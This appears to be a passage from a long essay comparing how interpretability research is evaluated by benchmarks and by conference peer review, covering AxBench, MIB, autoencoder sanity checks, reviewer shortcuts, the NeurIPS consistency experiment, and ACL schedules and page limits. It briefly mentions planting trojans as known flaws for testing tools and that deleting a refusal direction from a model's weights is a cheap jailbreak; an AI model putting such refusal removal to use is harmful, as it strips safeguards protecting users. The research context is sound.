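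The song titles are too consistent to be chance, but the pattern comes partly from the Quora data set. The essay's rule about checking every source covers this case, but it doesn't identify the sources, and a researcher who never thinks of the data set won't check it. Adebayo et al. and Bolukbasi et al. found the answer by using controls: a network with random weights, a random direction and a second collection of text.

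### Benchmarks as an alternative

Other researchers concerned with safety drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of trusted measures. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey by Tilman Räuker and colleagues, called for rigorous benchmarks and suggested testing whether a tool can rediscover known flaws in a network. It also proposed judging tools by whether they help engineers diagnose and fix models. Testing with known flaws partly addresses the worry about unvalidated metrics, because evaluators know the right answer in advance. They can plant a flaw on purpose, such as a trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) still described most evaluations of interpretability tools as ad hoc.

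Two large benchmarks appeared in 2025, both led by academics. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting and controlling concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of autoencoder features, and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The detection score is again the chance of ranking a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, the method has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an ordinary request. Another language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance and fluency. The benchmark combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. These are averages over the four layers:

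| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

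The probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, which is further evidence that reading information from a model differs from controlling its behaviour. The word-count result is a bigger problem for the benchmark, because that method doesn't use the model's activations yet came within three points of the best score. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything inside the model. The autoencoders' low detection score came mostly from bad feature labels, since using labelled texts to choose features instead raised it from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that label quality was part of the problem.

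Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled autoencoder features by matching them with tags from Stack Exchange posts. Steering with the best-matched features scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours steering, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and steering on new, simpler ones, on which prompting had also improved. They also read the steered texts and found several that the judge had scored zero for the concept, even though the texts were about the right subject or one very close to it. A small trial with students gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular methods. Reading the texts closely, much as Olah and Jermyn had recommended, exposed faults in the metric.

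Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts. Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the history of the two communities, was one of the leaders, and the team thanked Nanda for early feedback. To score a circuit, they replace everything outside it with activations from a second input and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

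$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference. In the invented example about Mary and John, the full model scores 3 and replacing everything gives −3. A circuit that scores 2.4 would have an *f* of 5.4/6, or 0.9. The benchmark averages the distance between *f* and 1 over many circuit sizes, so a good method scores near zero.

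The team also trained a small model with a known circuit for the same task. They could then check directly how well each method ranked the real connections above the irrelevant ones:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
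| A fast approximation of patching (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two kinds of test disagree. The fast approximation and information flow methods did equally well on the known circuit but very differently on the real models. Patching each connection did best on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the known circuit. A good distance score is therefore not yet reliable evidence of having found the right circuit. The disagreement doesn't prove that the distance measure is wrong, because the models differ and Mueller and colleagues ran the slow patching method on fewer examples.

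A separate track tests whether a model stores a particular variable. Suppose a model adds numbers by keeping track of whether to carry a one, as in 17 + 25 but not 30 + 47. Replacing the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second should then change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method, distributed alignment search, produced the predicted answers 54% of the time on Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. On Gemma 2, all the methods performed at chance. The score doesn't show whether the methods failed or the models don't carry ones at all.

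The predictions worked better for multiple-choice questions, where the variable was the position of the right answer. On Gemma 2, distributed alignment search averaged 77%, ordinary neurons 63% and autoencoder features 51%. But distributed alignment search trains its directions to maximise this score, which leaves it open to the problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda had found, and testing on new examples would not expose that problem.

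### Metrics that random features can pass

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard autoencoder metrics on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs tested explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

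They then trained autoencoders on real models but kept some parts random or close to random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, while normal autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The editing comparison overstates the problem, because the 0.73 came from a version whose directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. That leaves room to learn a good deal, and versions with completely frozen parts scored only about 0.6. Looking at the features did not settle the matter either, because many of those from the partly random autoencoders seemed meaningful, such as one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

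Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the autoencoders normally but randomised the language model, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers. For the larger models, automatic interpretability scores were often about as high when the model was randomised as when it was trained. Metrics that use labelled data distinguished the two better. *SAEBench* (2025), another benchmark, found that autoencoders from a trained model clearly beat those from a random one on most of these metrics.

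Researchers reading through features had noticed that many respond to only one token. Heap and colleagues turned this observation into a measure of how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models stayed simple. They warned that the spread does not directly measure how abstract a feature is, but it showed a difference between trained and random models that interpretability scores had often not shown.

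## Novelty and benchmark gains in peer review

Researchers who disagree about metrics still submit to the same conferences, where reviewers decide whether a result is new enough and good enough to publish. Safety researchers complain that these reviewers reward novelty and benchmark gains more than understanding. A reviewer may also weigh one of these over the other, accepting a routine paper because it tops a leaderboard or rejecting a paper that tops one because its method is a small change to an old one.

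### Nanda's objection to novelty

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda calls novelty "often overemphasized" because it encourages shaky claims. He writes that once someone has made a preliminary case for a claim, doing the work properly can seem less exciting, even though it gives later researchers a firmer base.

Nanda wants reviewers to consider novelty, but he would call a paper novel if its results should change the probabilities that readers assign to claims they care about. Under this definition, replications of doubtful findings and negative results for promising ideas count as novel. He infers from the choices of reviewers and researchers that many of them disagree with this definition, but he gives no data.

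The same test explains his concession that a lack of novelty sometimes makes him uninterested in a paper too. If a reader gives an outcome the probability *p*, the reader's uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a reader gives a shaky claim an even chance of being true, a conclusive replication attempt provides one bit of information, whatever the result. Testing an established method on one more standard task provides only 0.29 bits on average if the reader is already 95% sure it will work. A failure would be more surprising, but Nanda points out that it might just mean the researchers were unlucky or incompetent.

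How new a paper looks also depends on its presentation. Nanda gives the example of his own work on refusal, which found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request. Other researchers had already found concepts represented as directions and knew that further training could remove a model's refusals. He and his co-authors had to explain that refusal was an especially interesting concept to study this way, that they had shown larger effects on more models than earlier attempts, and that deleting the direction from the weights was a very cheap jailbreak. A reviewer who missed that explanation could reasonably have called the paper incremental.

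Nanda says he prefers to do whatever work has the most scientific value and fit it to peer review at the end. He admits that he is in a fortunate position and that publication matters for other people's careers.

### Earlier critics in academia

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had made a related criticism seven years earlier, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). Among other things, they objected to papers that introduce several changes at once, report a better score and never test which change produced it. They wanted reviewers to favor a paper that reports one simple, effective idea and two negative results over a paper that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without testing them separately. They suspected that strong results had led reviewers to excuse weak arguments, and that the field was growing faster than its supply of experienced reviewers.

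Both were academics, but Steinhardt also worked on AI safety. He later co-wrote Nanda's paper on grokking and the paper on indirect object identification, so the academics and safety researchers who made this complaint overlapped.

In an April 2020 blog post, *Peer review in NLP: reject-if-not-SOTA*, NLP researcher Anna Rogers argued that overloaded reviewers were judging papers by whether they achieved a "state of the art" (SOTA) result, the best published score on a benchmark. She said this quick test hurt papers that contribute something other than a higher score. Rogers later wrote reviewing guidelines for the ACL and helped run its 2023 conference.

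In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied which qualities researchers emphasize in their own papers. They annotated 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, another general machine-learning conference, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. Performance was the most common value, and novelty was among the top six. These findings fit both halves of the complaint only loosely, because authors may stress performance either to satisfy reviewers or because they care about it themselves. The sample also included no ACL papers.

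The best evidence about opinion within NLP is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael and colleagues ran in mid-2022. Of the NLP researchers who answered, 88% agreed that the field focused too much on benchmarks. Respondents also overestimated how much their colleagues believed in benchmarks. A reviewer with that mistaken impression might demand higher benchmark scores because they think the community wants them, though the survey did not test this.

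About two in five also agreed that most research on interpreting black-box models was on the wrong track. Many academics therefore shared Nanda's low opinion of academic interpretability, although the question did not cover what was wrong with the research or whether reviewers were to blame. The respondents were volunteers, so both figures may overstate discontent.

### What NLP conferences tell reviewers

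By then NLP conferences had already changed their reviewer instructions. ACL-IJCNLP (2021), that year's main ACL conference, told reviewers not to reject papers just because their results fell short of the state of the art. Its organisers admitted that some reviewers at earlier conferences had "placed too much emphasis on SOTA performance" and had given low scores to any system that didn't reach it. They suggested asking "state of which art?" instead, since a paper might improve efficiency or interpretability.

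The conference listed eight reasons for rejection that are often invalid, including a simple method, a narrow topic, a result below the state of the art and a topic so new that nobody in NLP had worked on it before. Lack of novelty and negative results were not on the list, so the conference had addressed the complaint about benchmarks but hardly touched the one about novelty, which Nanda later stressed.

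In 2021, Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein wrote the first reviewer guidelines for ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared system that reviews papers for the main NLP conferences. They included a longer list of shortcuts, which they called "lazy thinking". Its 14 entries included "the results are not novel" and "the results are negative". The original advice on novelty was only that reviewers should support such a broad claim with references.

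The current ACL Rolling Review guidelines go further and require a reviewer who thinks a method has already been published to name the earlier work. They also say that reproductions, reimplementations and analyses are in scope and "deserve a fair hearing", even if a reviewer considers such work unoriginal. They warn that a bias towards positive results contributes to hype, and say that the community needs to know when something that could have been expected to work fails.

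In contrast to Nanda's complaint, one entry in the list warns against rejecting a paper because it has no precedent, on the grounds that more novel papers tend to be harder to publish. Reviewers may well ask for a new twist on familiar kinds of paper and also distrust unfamiliar kinds. Early work on circuits could have met more of the distrust, since few reviewers had seen anything like it.

### How often reviewers take the shortcuts

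A rule against a practice shows that organisers thought it common enough to forbid. ACL 2023 also collected some figures on frequency by letting authors flag problems in the reviews of their papers. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) report in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* that authors flagged 12.9% of the 12,606 reviews. The most frequent complaint, raised against 678 reviews (5.38% of the total), was that the reviewer had relied on a shortcut such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA".

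Most papers had three reviews. If the flagged reviews were spread at random, about 15% of papers would have received at least one. An author who submits regularly would therefore encounter the problem before long, even though most reviews don't have it.

The figure depends on the judgement of people with a stake in the outcome. About 95% of complaints concerned reviews in which at least one of the two main scores was 3 or lower, and area chairs' comments suggested that many complaints were not fully justified. On the other hand, 100 papers were withdrawn after review, and some of their authors may have had grounds for complaint that the conference never counted. The category also combines novelty with benchmarks, so it is unclear which shortcut was more common.

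Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW*, separated the two. They started with 684 reviews of 476 papers that had gone through ARR in 2022. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages from the reviews' weaknesses sections, mostly single sentences, that might be lazy thinking. Doctoral students with reviewing experience sorted 500 of these by type, and a more senior researcher settled disagreements. A language model trained on their labels sorted the other 1,276.

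The most common type in the 500 passages was a request for extra experiments without proper justification. Complaints about novelty and about language errors came next, and "not SOTA" was not among the top three. Purkayastha and colleagues show the counts only in a bar chart whose scale ends at 80, so "not novel" accounts for fewer than about 80 passages, and "not SOTA" for fewer still.

Both types were more common among the passages that the model sorted. Purkayastha and colleagues attribute this to fast progress, which quickly makes the best score obsolete, and to reviewers who invoke novelty without enough justification. The model's labels are weaker evidence, however, because they matched the students' labels only 59% of the time in a test on 50 passages.

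The students often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31 when they used ARR's definitions. It rose to 0.52 after Purkayastha and colleagues expanded the definitions and added examples. Some of the types also overlap. One example of "too simple" begins with the remark that the paper does not contain "a whole lot of new content", which another reader might classify as a comment on novelty.

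*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had similar results. Annotators labeled 1,309 sentences from 100 reviews, half from ARR in 2022 and half from EMNLP 2024, another main NLP conference. This time a passage could have several labels. The two most common types of lazy thinking were requests for extra experiments and remarks that the authors should have done something else.

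These counts support the complaint about novelty better than the one about benchmark scores, though reviewers can demand better numbers in other ways. In one passage labelled as a request for extra experiments, a reviewer asks for tests on more datasets to make the evaluation more comprehensive. For a paper that studies one circuit in one small model, that request may be harder to meet than a demand to beat a score. But it pushes authors towards more evidence, while Nanda worried that reviewers push them towards shaky claims.

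Neither dataset connects the remarks to decisions. A reviewer can call a paper "not very novel" and still recommend it. In the example that opens the 2025 study, the reviewer calls an improvement incremental, then adds that this is probably not a weakness in itself.

### Acceptance rates at ACL 2023

If reviewers held a lack of novelty against papers, reproduction studies should do badly. At ACL 2023 they did better than any other type of paper. Authors said at submission what their papers contributed, and could choose more than one type. Rogers and colleagues compared acceptance rates across the 3,847 papers that reached a decision through the conference's own review process:

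| Type of contribution | Share of submissions (%) | Accepted, with this type (%) | Accepted, without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction study | 2.08 | 66.25 | 46.51 |
| Theory | 3.8 | 56.85 | 46.53 |
| Position paper | 2.57 | 53.54 | 46.74 |
| Interpretability | 25.29 | 51.8 | 45.27 |
| Engineering experiment | 61.5 | 46.66 | 47.33 |
| Survey | 1.64 | 44.44 | 46.96 |

The rate for reproduction studies comes from only 80 papers, of which the conference accepted 53. Even so, the gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it remained statistically significant when Rogers and colleagues controlled for other features of the papers, such as length and whether a preprint existed. Engineering experiments, which include most attempts to beat the state of the art, had no advantage.

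Interpretability papers also did slightly better than average. The advantage held outside the interpretability track, where the conference accepted 51.61% of papers with an interpretability contribution and 45.18% of those without one, so it was not due only to specialist reviewers in that track.

The rates are limited as evidence against the complaint in three ways. First, researchers who expect reviewers to dislike replications may submit only their strongest ones, or never start. Only one submission in 48 was a reproduction study, which fits this explanation. Second, negative results were not a type of contribution, so nobody knows how they fared. Third, ACL 2023 had just changed its process to protect unusual papers. It matched reviewers to papers partly by type of contribution, and succeeded for about 85% of reviews. Rogers and colleagues can't tell whether the matching produced the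 good results. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what a safety researcher would have faced in 2020 or 2021.

ACL 2023 accepted papers either to its main programme or to Findings, a companion publication for sound work that misses the main programme. Reviewers scored soundness and excitement separately. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) defined excitement to include novelty, significance and likely interest to the community. The plan was for Findings to take any sound paper, while excitement would help decide which papers reached the main programme. Novelty still counted, but a lack of it was no longer supposed to prevent a sound paper from being published.

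The results for the interpretability track are consistent with that plan. Of its 189 direct submissions, 24.3% reached the main programme, compared with 20.7% across all tracks. The difference was much larger for Findings, at 28.0% against 18.4%. Reviewers may have found more of these papers sound than exciting, but the track's 99 accepted papers are too few to be confident of this.

Papers could also be accepted without exciting every reviewer. Among papers in the main programme, 39% had one reviewer whose excitement score fell below the conference's threshold, while only 11% had one who doubted their soundness.

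### The NeurIPS consistency experiment

Nanda's second objection to peer review is that its decisions are close to random. He has told authors that a randomised trial showed review to be a random number generator, because a second committee rejected half of the spotlight papers (the small group chosen for special attention).

He was referring to an experiment at NeurIPS. In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and the conference's other programme chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random, 882 papers, and sent each to two committees that worked independently. One committee accepted 206 of them and the other 195:

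| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. Each rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the other accepted. If both had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed about 35% of the time, and each would have rejected 77% of the other's choices. Review was therefore more consistent than a lottery, but much noisier than most authors would like.

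Nanda is right about the spotlights. One committee chose 25 and the other 23, and each rejected 13 of the other's choices. These are small numbers, but random selection would have led to about 18 or 19 rejections each time, so his description of review as a random number generator is an exaggeration.

In their policies for ACL 2023, Rogers and colleagues concluded from NeurIPS results that reviewers identify low-quality papers quite reliably. The 2021 NeurIPS totals support this only modestly. When one of the two committees reviewing a paper did not accept it, the other also did not accept it 85% of the time, compared with the 77% expected if papers had been accepted at random at the same rate.

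The experiment says nothing about a preference for novelty. Suppose that a committee's score *s* for a paper depends on its quality *q*, its novelty *n* and an error *e* that differs between committees:

$$s = q + bn + e$$

Here *b* is the weight that reviewers give to novelty. If two committees score the same paper and share the same *b*, the difference between their scores is

$$s_1 - s_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

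The novelty term cancels when the two committees' decisions are compared, so their rate of agreement does not show how strong a preference for novelty they share, if any. If reviewers differ in how much they care about novelty, that difference appears in the results as noise, along with every other difference in taste. Measuring *b* would require papers of similar quality that differ in novelty, which the organisers did not try to find.

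Scores at ACL 2023 were noisy too. Rogers and colleagues had hoped soundness would produce more agreement than a single overall score, because its criteria are more objective. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and equals 1 when reviewers agree perfectly. It was 0.32 for soundness and 0.31 for excitement, almost the same as for the overall score at EMNLP 2022. Reviewers agreed more often that an accepted paper was sound than that it was exciting, but mainly because nearly every accepted paper had received passing scores for soundness.

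### Papers that reviewers accepted

Some of the best-known work by safety researchers passed peer review. In 2023, ICLR accepted the paper on indirect object identification and Nanda's paper on grokking, the latter as a spotlight. Both papers explained how a small network performs a narrow task, without beating a benchmark. Their acceptance is good evidence that machine-learning reviewers would accept work whose main contribution was understanding.

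ICLR's acceptance of the two papers is weaker evidence about whether reviewers demand novelty, because both papers were clearly novel. "Interpretability in the Wild" introduced path patching and described an unusually detailed circuit, and "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" reverse-engineered a network that had learned modular addition. Their acceptance doesn't show how the same reviewers would have treated a careful check of someone else's circuit. And since ICLR is not an NLP conference, its decisions are little evidence of how NLP reviewers behave.

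Reviewers for ACL 2022 accepted Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, which criticised their own field's habits. Bowman, who also worked on the Metasurvey, argued that NLP researchers often react to hype by making language technology look less capable than it is. One of his examples was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages and saw the average score of 16 systems fall from 75% to 36%. Researchers kept citing the result as a fact about current systems after newer ones had become much better at the test. Bowman thought such claims damaged the field's credibility and left people less prepared for the effects of more advanced AI, a concern he shared with safety researchers.

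His paper, which had no new method and no benchmark result, also complicates the defence of negative results. ARR warns reviewers not to assume that scientific questions are worth asking only about the best models, and the warning is right for many questions. But an outdated model's failure doesn't support a claim that language models cannot do something. A reviewer who asks for a test on a stronger system may then be checking the claim, even if the request looks like a demand for state-of-the-art results.

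All these papers were accepted, so we can learn little from them about the papers that were rejected. If reviewers had rejected ten sound replications for every circuit paper they accepted, the published record would look much the same. Many safety researchers also posted their work on forums without submitting it anywhere, so there are no review decisions to examine for that work. But ICLR keeps the reviews of rejected papers online, and someone could use them to sort its interpretability submissions into new methods, replications and negative results, then compare how reviewers treated papers with equally strong evidence across these groups.

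## Review time, page limits and anonymity rules

Peer review takes months, and conferences limit the length of papers. Safety researchers complain that both suit exploratory work badly, because people who don't yet know what they will find want quick feedback and room to show their evidence. Conferences publish their deadlines and formatting rules, so anyone can check the wait and the page limit.

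### One paper's way through review

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) collects reviews of NLP papers in fixed cycles, and a conference then uses those reviews to decide whether to accept a paper. According to ARR's *Dates and Venues*, the cycles were eight weeks long from October 2022 to February 2025 and have been ten weeks long since May 2025, which allows about five a year.

The last submission deadline for the 2026 main ACL conference was 5 January. Under the schedule in ACL's *Main Conference* call, a team that submitted a paper that day received its reviews and an area chair's summary on 10 March. The team then had four days to commit the paper, which means asking the conference to decide on it. The decision came on 4 April, 89 days after submission, and the main sessions began on 5 July, 181 days after submission.

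If ACL rejected the paper, the team had already missed ARR's next deadline, 16 March, because ACL was still considering the paper then and ARR doesn't review papers under consideration elsewhere. The team could submit a revised version on 25 May. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* set early July for the authors' response to the new reviews, 30 July for the area chair's summary and 20 August for the decision, 227 days after the first submission. EMNLP met in late October, about 290 days after that submission. Many papers take this longer route or are never accepted. ACL 2023 rejected more than half of the papers that reached a decision.

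The conference calendar causes more of the extra delay than reviewing does. The team could have skipped the second round and sent EMNLP its January reviews, but EMNLP would still have decided on 20 August. A team that finished its paper one day after the January deadline would also have waited until 20 August for a decision from a main conference. It could have had its reviews by 21 May, but nothing more would have happened for ten weeks. ACL's peer review committee has considered cutting the number of cycles to match the number of conferences. Its members disagreed even about what the problem was, so they surveyed researchers in October 2024 before recommending anything.

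Resubmitting a paper to ARR is supposed to be easier than submitting it the first time. By default it goes back to the same reviewers, who should check whether the authors have fixed the earlier problems and avoid raising new ones. *Resubmission does not work as intended in ARR* (2025), a blog post by a researcher who had tried it, reports that all the reviewers raised new issues and one submitted almost the same review as before. The area chair agreed that the reviewers had not followed the guidelines, but the conference rejected the paper anyway. The post covers one paper in detail, so it can't show how often this happens.

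NeurIPS, which runs its own reviews, is slower to decide than ACL. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gives 6 May as the deadline and 24 September as the decision date, 141 days later. The conference begins on 6 December, 214 days after the deadline. After a rejection, the authors could submit to another machine-learning conference or to an NLP conference. ARR's next deadline was 12 October, and the area chairs' summaries of the reviews were due out on 17 December, 225 days after the NeurIPS deadline. No NLP conference would have made a decision by then.

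| Route in 2026 | Submission | Decision | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, accepted at the first attempt | 5 January | 4 April (89 days) | 5 July (181 days) |
| Rejected by ACL, then accepted by EMNLP | 5 January | 20 August (227 days) | Late October (about 290 days) |
| NeurIPS, accepted at the first attempt | 6 May | 24 September (141 days) | From 6 December (214 days) |
| Forum post | Any day | None | Readers can see it the same day |

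The wait also varies from year to year. ACL's 2027 submission deadline is 4 January and its main sessions start on 20 August, so even a paper accepted on the first attempt will be presented at least 228 days after the deadline.

### Being read and being certified

These dates show how long a team waits for a conference to certify its work. Readers can see the work sooner if the team also posts a preprint. NeurIPS allows this at any time under the authors' names, but ACL restricted it until 2024.

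Under the old rule, which ACL applied from 2018, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until the decision. The rule was meant to keep reviewers from learning whose work they were judging. Authors could leave up a preprint posted earlier, but ACL asked them not to publicise it. ACL counted any unreviewed paper posted online as a preprint, so a full write-up on a forum would probably have counted.

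With the 2026 dates, the old rule would have barred the ACL team from posting for 120 days, from 5 December to 4 April. After a rejection, the team would have had three weeks to post before the next ban began on 25 April. If it missed that gap and submitted to EMNLP, it would have had to wait until 20 August. A team that wanted early readers as well as a review therefore had to finish a public version a month before the deadline and then leave it unchanged, even if it found new results. This was particularly awkward for the many safety researchers who were used to posting findings as they made them.

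Saphra and Wiegreffe call the policy "a discouraging factor" in a footnote to their remark that mechanistic interpretability researchers had not turned to specialised NLP venues. They also cite a 2023 BlackboxNLP panel there, at which Nanda conceded this. They don't name anyone who stayed away because of the policy, so their account is plausible but second-hand.

The policy can explain only part of the separation. It applied to papers intended for an ACL venue, and until mid-2023 most safety researchers posted few preprints. In another footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe give the simpler explanation that these researchers preferred machine-learning venues and their own new workshops.

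ACL adopted a new policy on 12 January 2024 that lifted its preprint ban starting with the 15 February deadline. Authors must still remove their names from the submission itself, and ACL warns them not to overpublicise the public version, because it needs reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper. ACL Rolling Review still gives authors a small incentive to wait, by giving anonymous submissions priority in borderline decisions and making them eligible for special awards. The subject is no obstacle either, since ACL 2026 had explainability as its theme and invited work on the mechanisms inside models that control their behaviour.

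Peer-reviewed publication still matters to people who already have readers. Nanda writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that a first-author paper at a top conference can noticeably help a career, especially if it is the researcher's first or second. Peer review also affects who gets cited, because ACL expects authors to cite every relevant reviewed paper but may excuse them for missing unreviewed work, particularly if it is recent or little cited. An NLP researcher could therefore overlook years of forum posts without breaking the rules, but ACL would still expect a safety researcher who submitted a paper to cite the relevant published work on probing.

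### What fits in eight or nine pages

Long papers at NLP conferences may have eight pages of content, and short papers may have four. NeurIPS allows nine, including figures and tables. Both ARR and NeurIPS give accepted papers one more page. References, appendices and the limitations section that ARR requires don't count towards the limit.

Appendices have no page limit, so the limit on the main text controls what reviewers have to read more than what authors can publish. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) suggests putting long proofs, model settings and sample outputs in appendices, which its reviewers don't have to read. Anything readers need to judge the paper's claims belongs in the main text, and ARR may reject a paper without review if key material is in the appendix.

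That rule disadvantages papers that rely on the kind of close observation Olah and Jermyn defended. An appendix can easily hold 500 example sentences, but if a claim that a neuron responds to one concept depends on those sentences, reviewers ought to see them in the main text, which has room for perhaps a dozen. Bolukbasi and colleagues needed several datasets to show that a neuron in BERT with one apparent meaning had others. A short paper with the ten best sentences from a single dataset would have made a convincing but false case that the neuron had only one meaning.

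Conferences also review papers as PDFs, which can't hold the interactive figures common in safety researchers' online articles, where a reader can click on a feature to see the texts that activate it. Authors can supply code and data separately, or link to an anonymous copy online, but then the evidence is outside the paper.

Nanda's paper on grokking shows what a page limit can do to a project. He describes it as "more like two papers", each with its own claim:

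- The first claim was that the team had fully reverse-engineered a tiny transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. The evidence came from the network's weights and activations and from causal interventions.
- The second was that the circuit for this task forms gradually, well before the network's performance suddenly improves. The improvement comes later, when the network gets rid of what it had memorised. To show this, the team designed measures that tracked the circuit during training, and these began to shift well before the jump.

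The team also had to give background for each claim. For the first, it had to explain what it means to reverse-engineer a network from its weights, which many readers had never come across. For the second, it had to describe earlier research on grokking. Nanda recalls that there were no standard methods to follow, so the team also had to argue that its evidence was worth believing. Someone who trains a probe can cite earlier papers for all of this. The same page limit leaves less room for results in a new field than in an established one. This is a good argument for the complaint as it stood in 2022, but it weakens as reviewers become familiar with circuits.

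Splitting the work into two papers, the obvious solution, has its own risks. ARR now requires related papers that share authors and are under review at the same time to cite each other and explain how they differ, and they may not claim the same contributions. NeurIPS may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental. In any case, ICLR accepted the grokking paper in its compressed form.

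Articles in the Transformer Circuits thread have no page limit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025, examines about ten behaviours of one model, including how it plans rhymes and why it refuses some requests. A separate article describes the method. A nine-page limit would leave less than a page for each behaviour, including diagrams. The authors could submit two or three of the case studies as a conference paper, but readers would lose the variety, which is much of the article's value.

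### What compression takes out and puts in

Nanda regrets that papers often leave out dead ends, the steps needed to get an experiment to work, the ways it failed, advice for anyone who wants to repeat it, and the researcher's hunches about the larger picture. He thinks this kind of knowledge is often among the most valuable results of a project.

But Nanda attributes its absence to the pressure to make every statement in a paper rigorous and defensible, not to the page limit. He suggests putting the rest in the first appendix or in a blog post published alongside the paper. Appendices have no page limit at any of these conferences, so there is room for it, but few people may read it there, since Nanda says only "superfans" read appendices.

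ARR also accepts only "completed" research, a rule that affects exploratory work more directly than the page limit does. A progress report on a half-understood circuit, of the kind researchers often post on forums to get advice, would be unsuitable however short it was. NeurIPS is more flexible. In 2026, authors could label a paper as a risky but promising idea with preliminary results, or as a negative result, and reviewers received separate guidance for each. NeurIPS warned that it expected the bar for both to be high.

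Some exploratory results need very little space. ARR recommends its four-page format for work such as negative results and failed reproductions, and says that a short paper should make one small, focused contribution. A team that spent two months on a hypothesis and then disproved it might have a contribution of that kind.

Condensing a project can also improve the research. Nanda tells authors to reduce it to one to three claims before they write anything, then ask whether the experiments support each claim and how it could be false even if the data are right. By that stage they usually know which experiment would be most decisive, and he advises them to run it if they have time. Someone who posts results week by week may never have to do this.

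He also argues that readers remember only a few sentences of any paper, so if authors don't choose what to leave out, readers may forget the most important part. On this view, a 60-page article has room for more evidence, but most readers won't necessarily learn more from it than from a nine-page one. The longer article helps the few readers who want to check the work or build on it, and in a young field these may be the readers who matter most.

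Nanda's advice to choose the most compelling experiments makes it harder for readers to spot cherry-picking. He recognises this danger and asks authors to show some randomly selected examples alongside the best ones, unless they claim only that something exists. However, the random examples take up space that is already scarce under the page limit.

### Journals that take long papers

Researchers who need more space can submit to a journal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in September 2025, and *Computational Linguistics* published the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues in 2026. Both passed peer review and are many times the length of a conference paper.

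Authors who choose a journal can still present their work at a conference. NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 journal papers would be presented at that year's conference, 64 of them from TMLR. Under Computational Linguistics' *EMNLP 2026* (2026), papers that the journal accepted by 16 July could, with some exceptions, go on the programme at EMNLP in October.

So the complaint about length applies only to conferences, not to peer review in general. The two papers are weaker evidence about exploratory work, because one is a survey and the other sets out a research agenda. Their reviewers didn't have to decide whether fifty pages of unfamiliar observations about one network amounted to a result. The survey does show that researchers can read and use a paper long before a journal certifies it, since Saphra and Wiegreffe cited it in 2024, two years before it was published.

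### The load on reviewers in 2026

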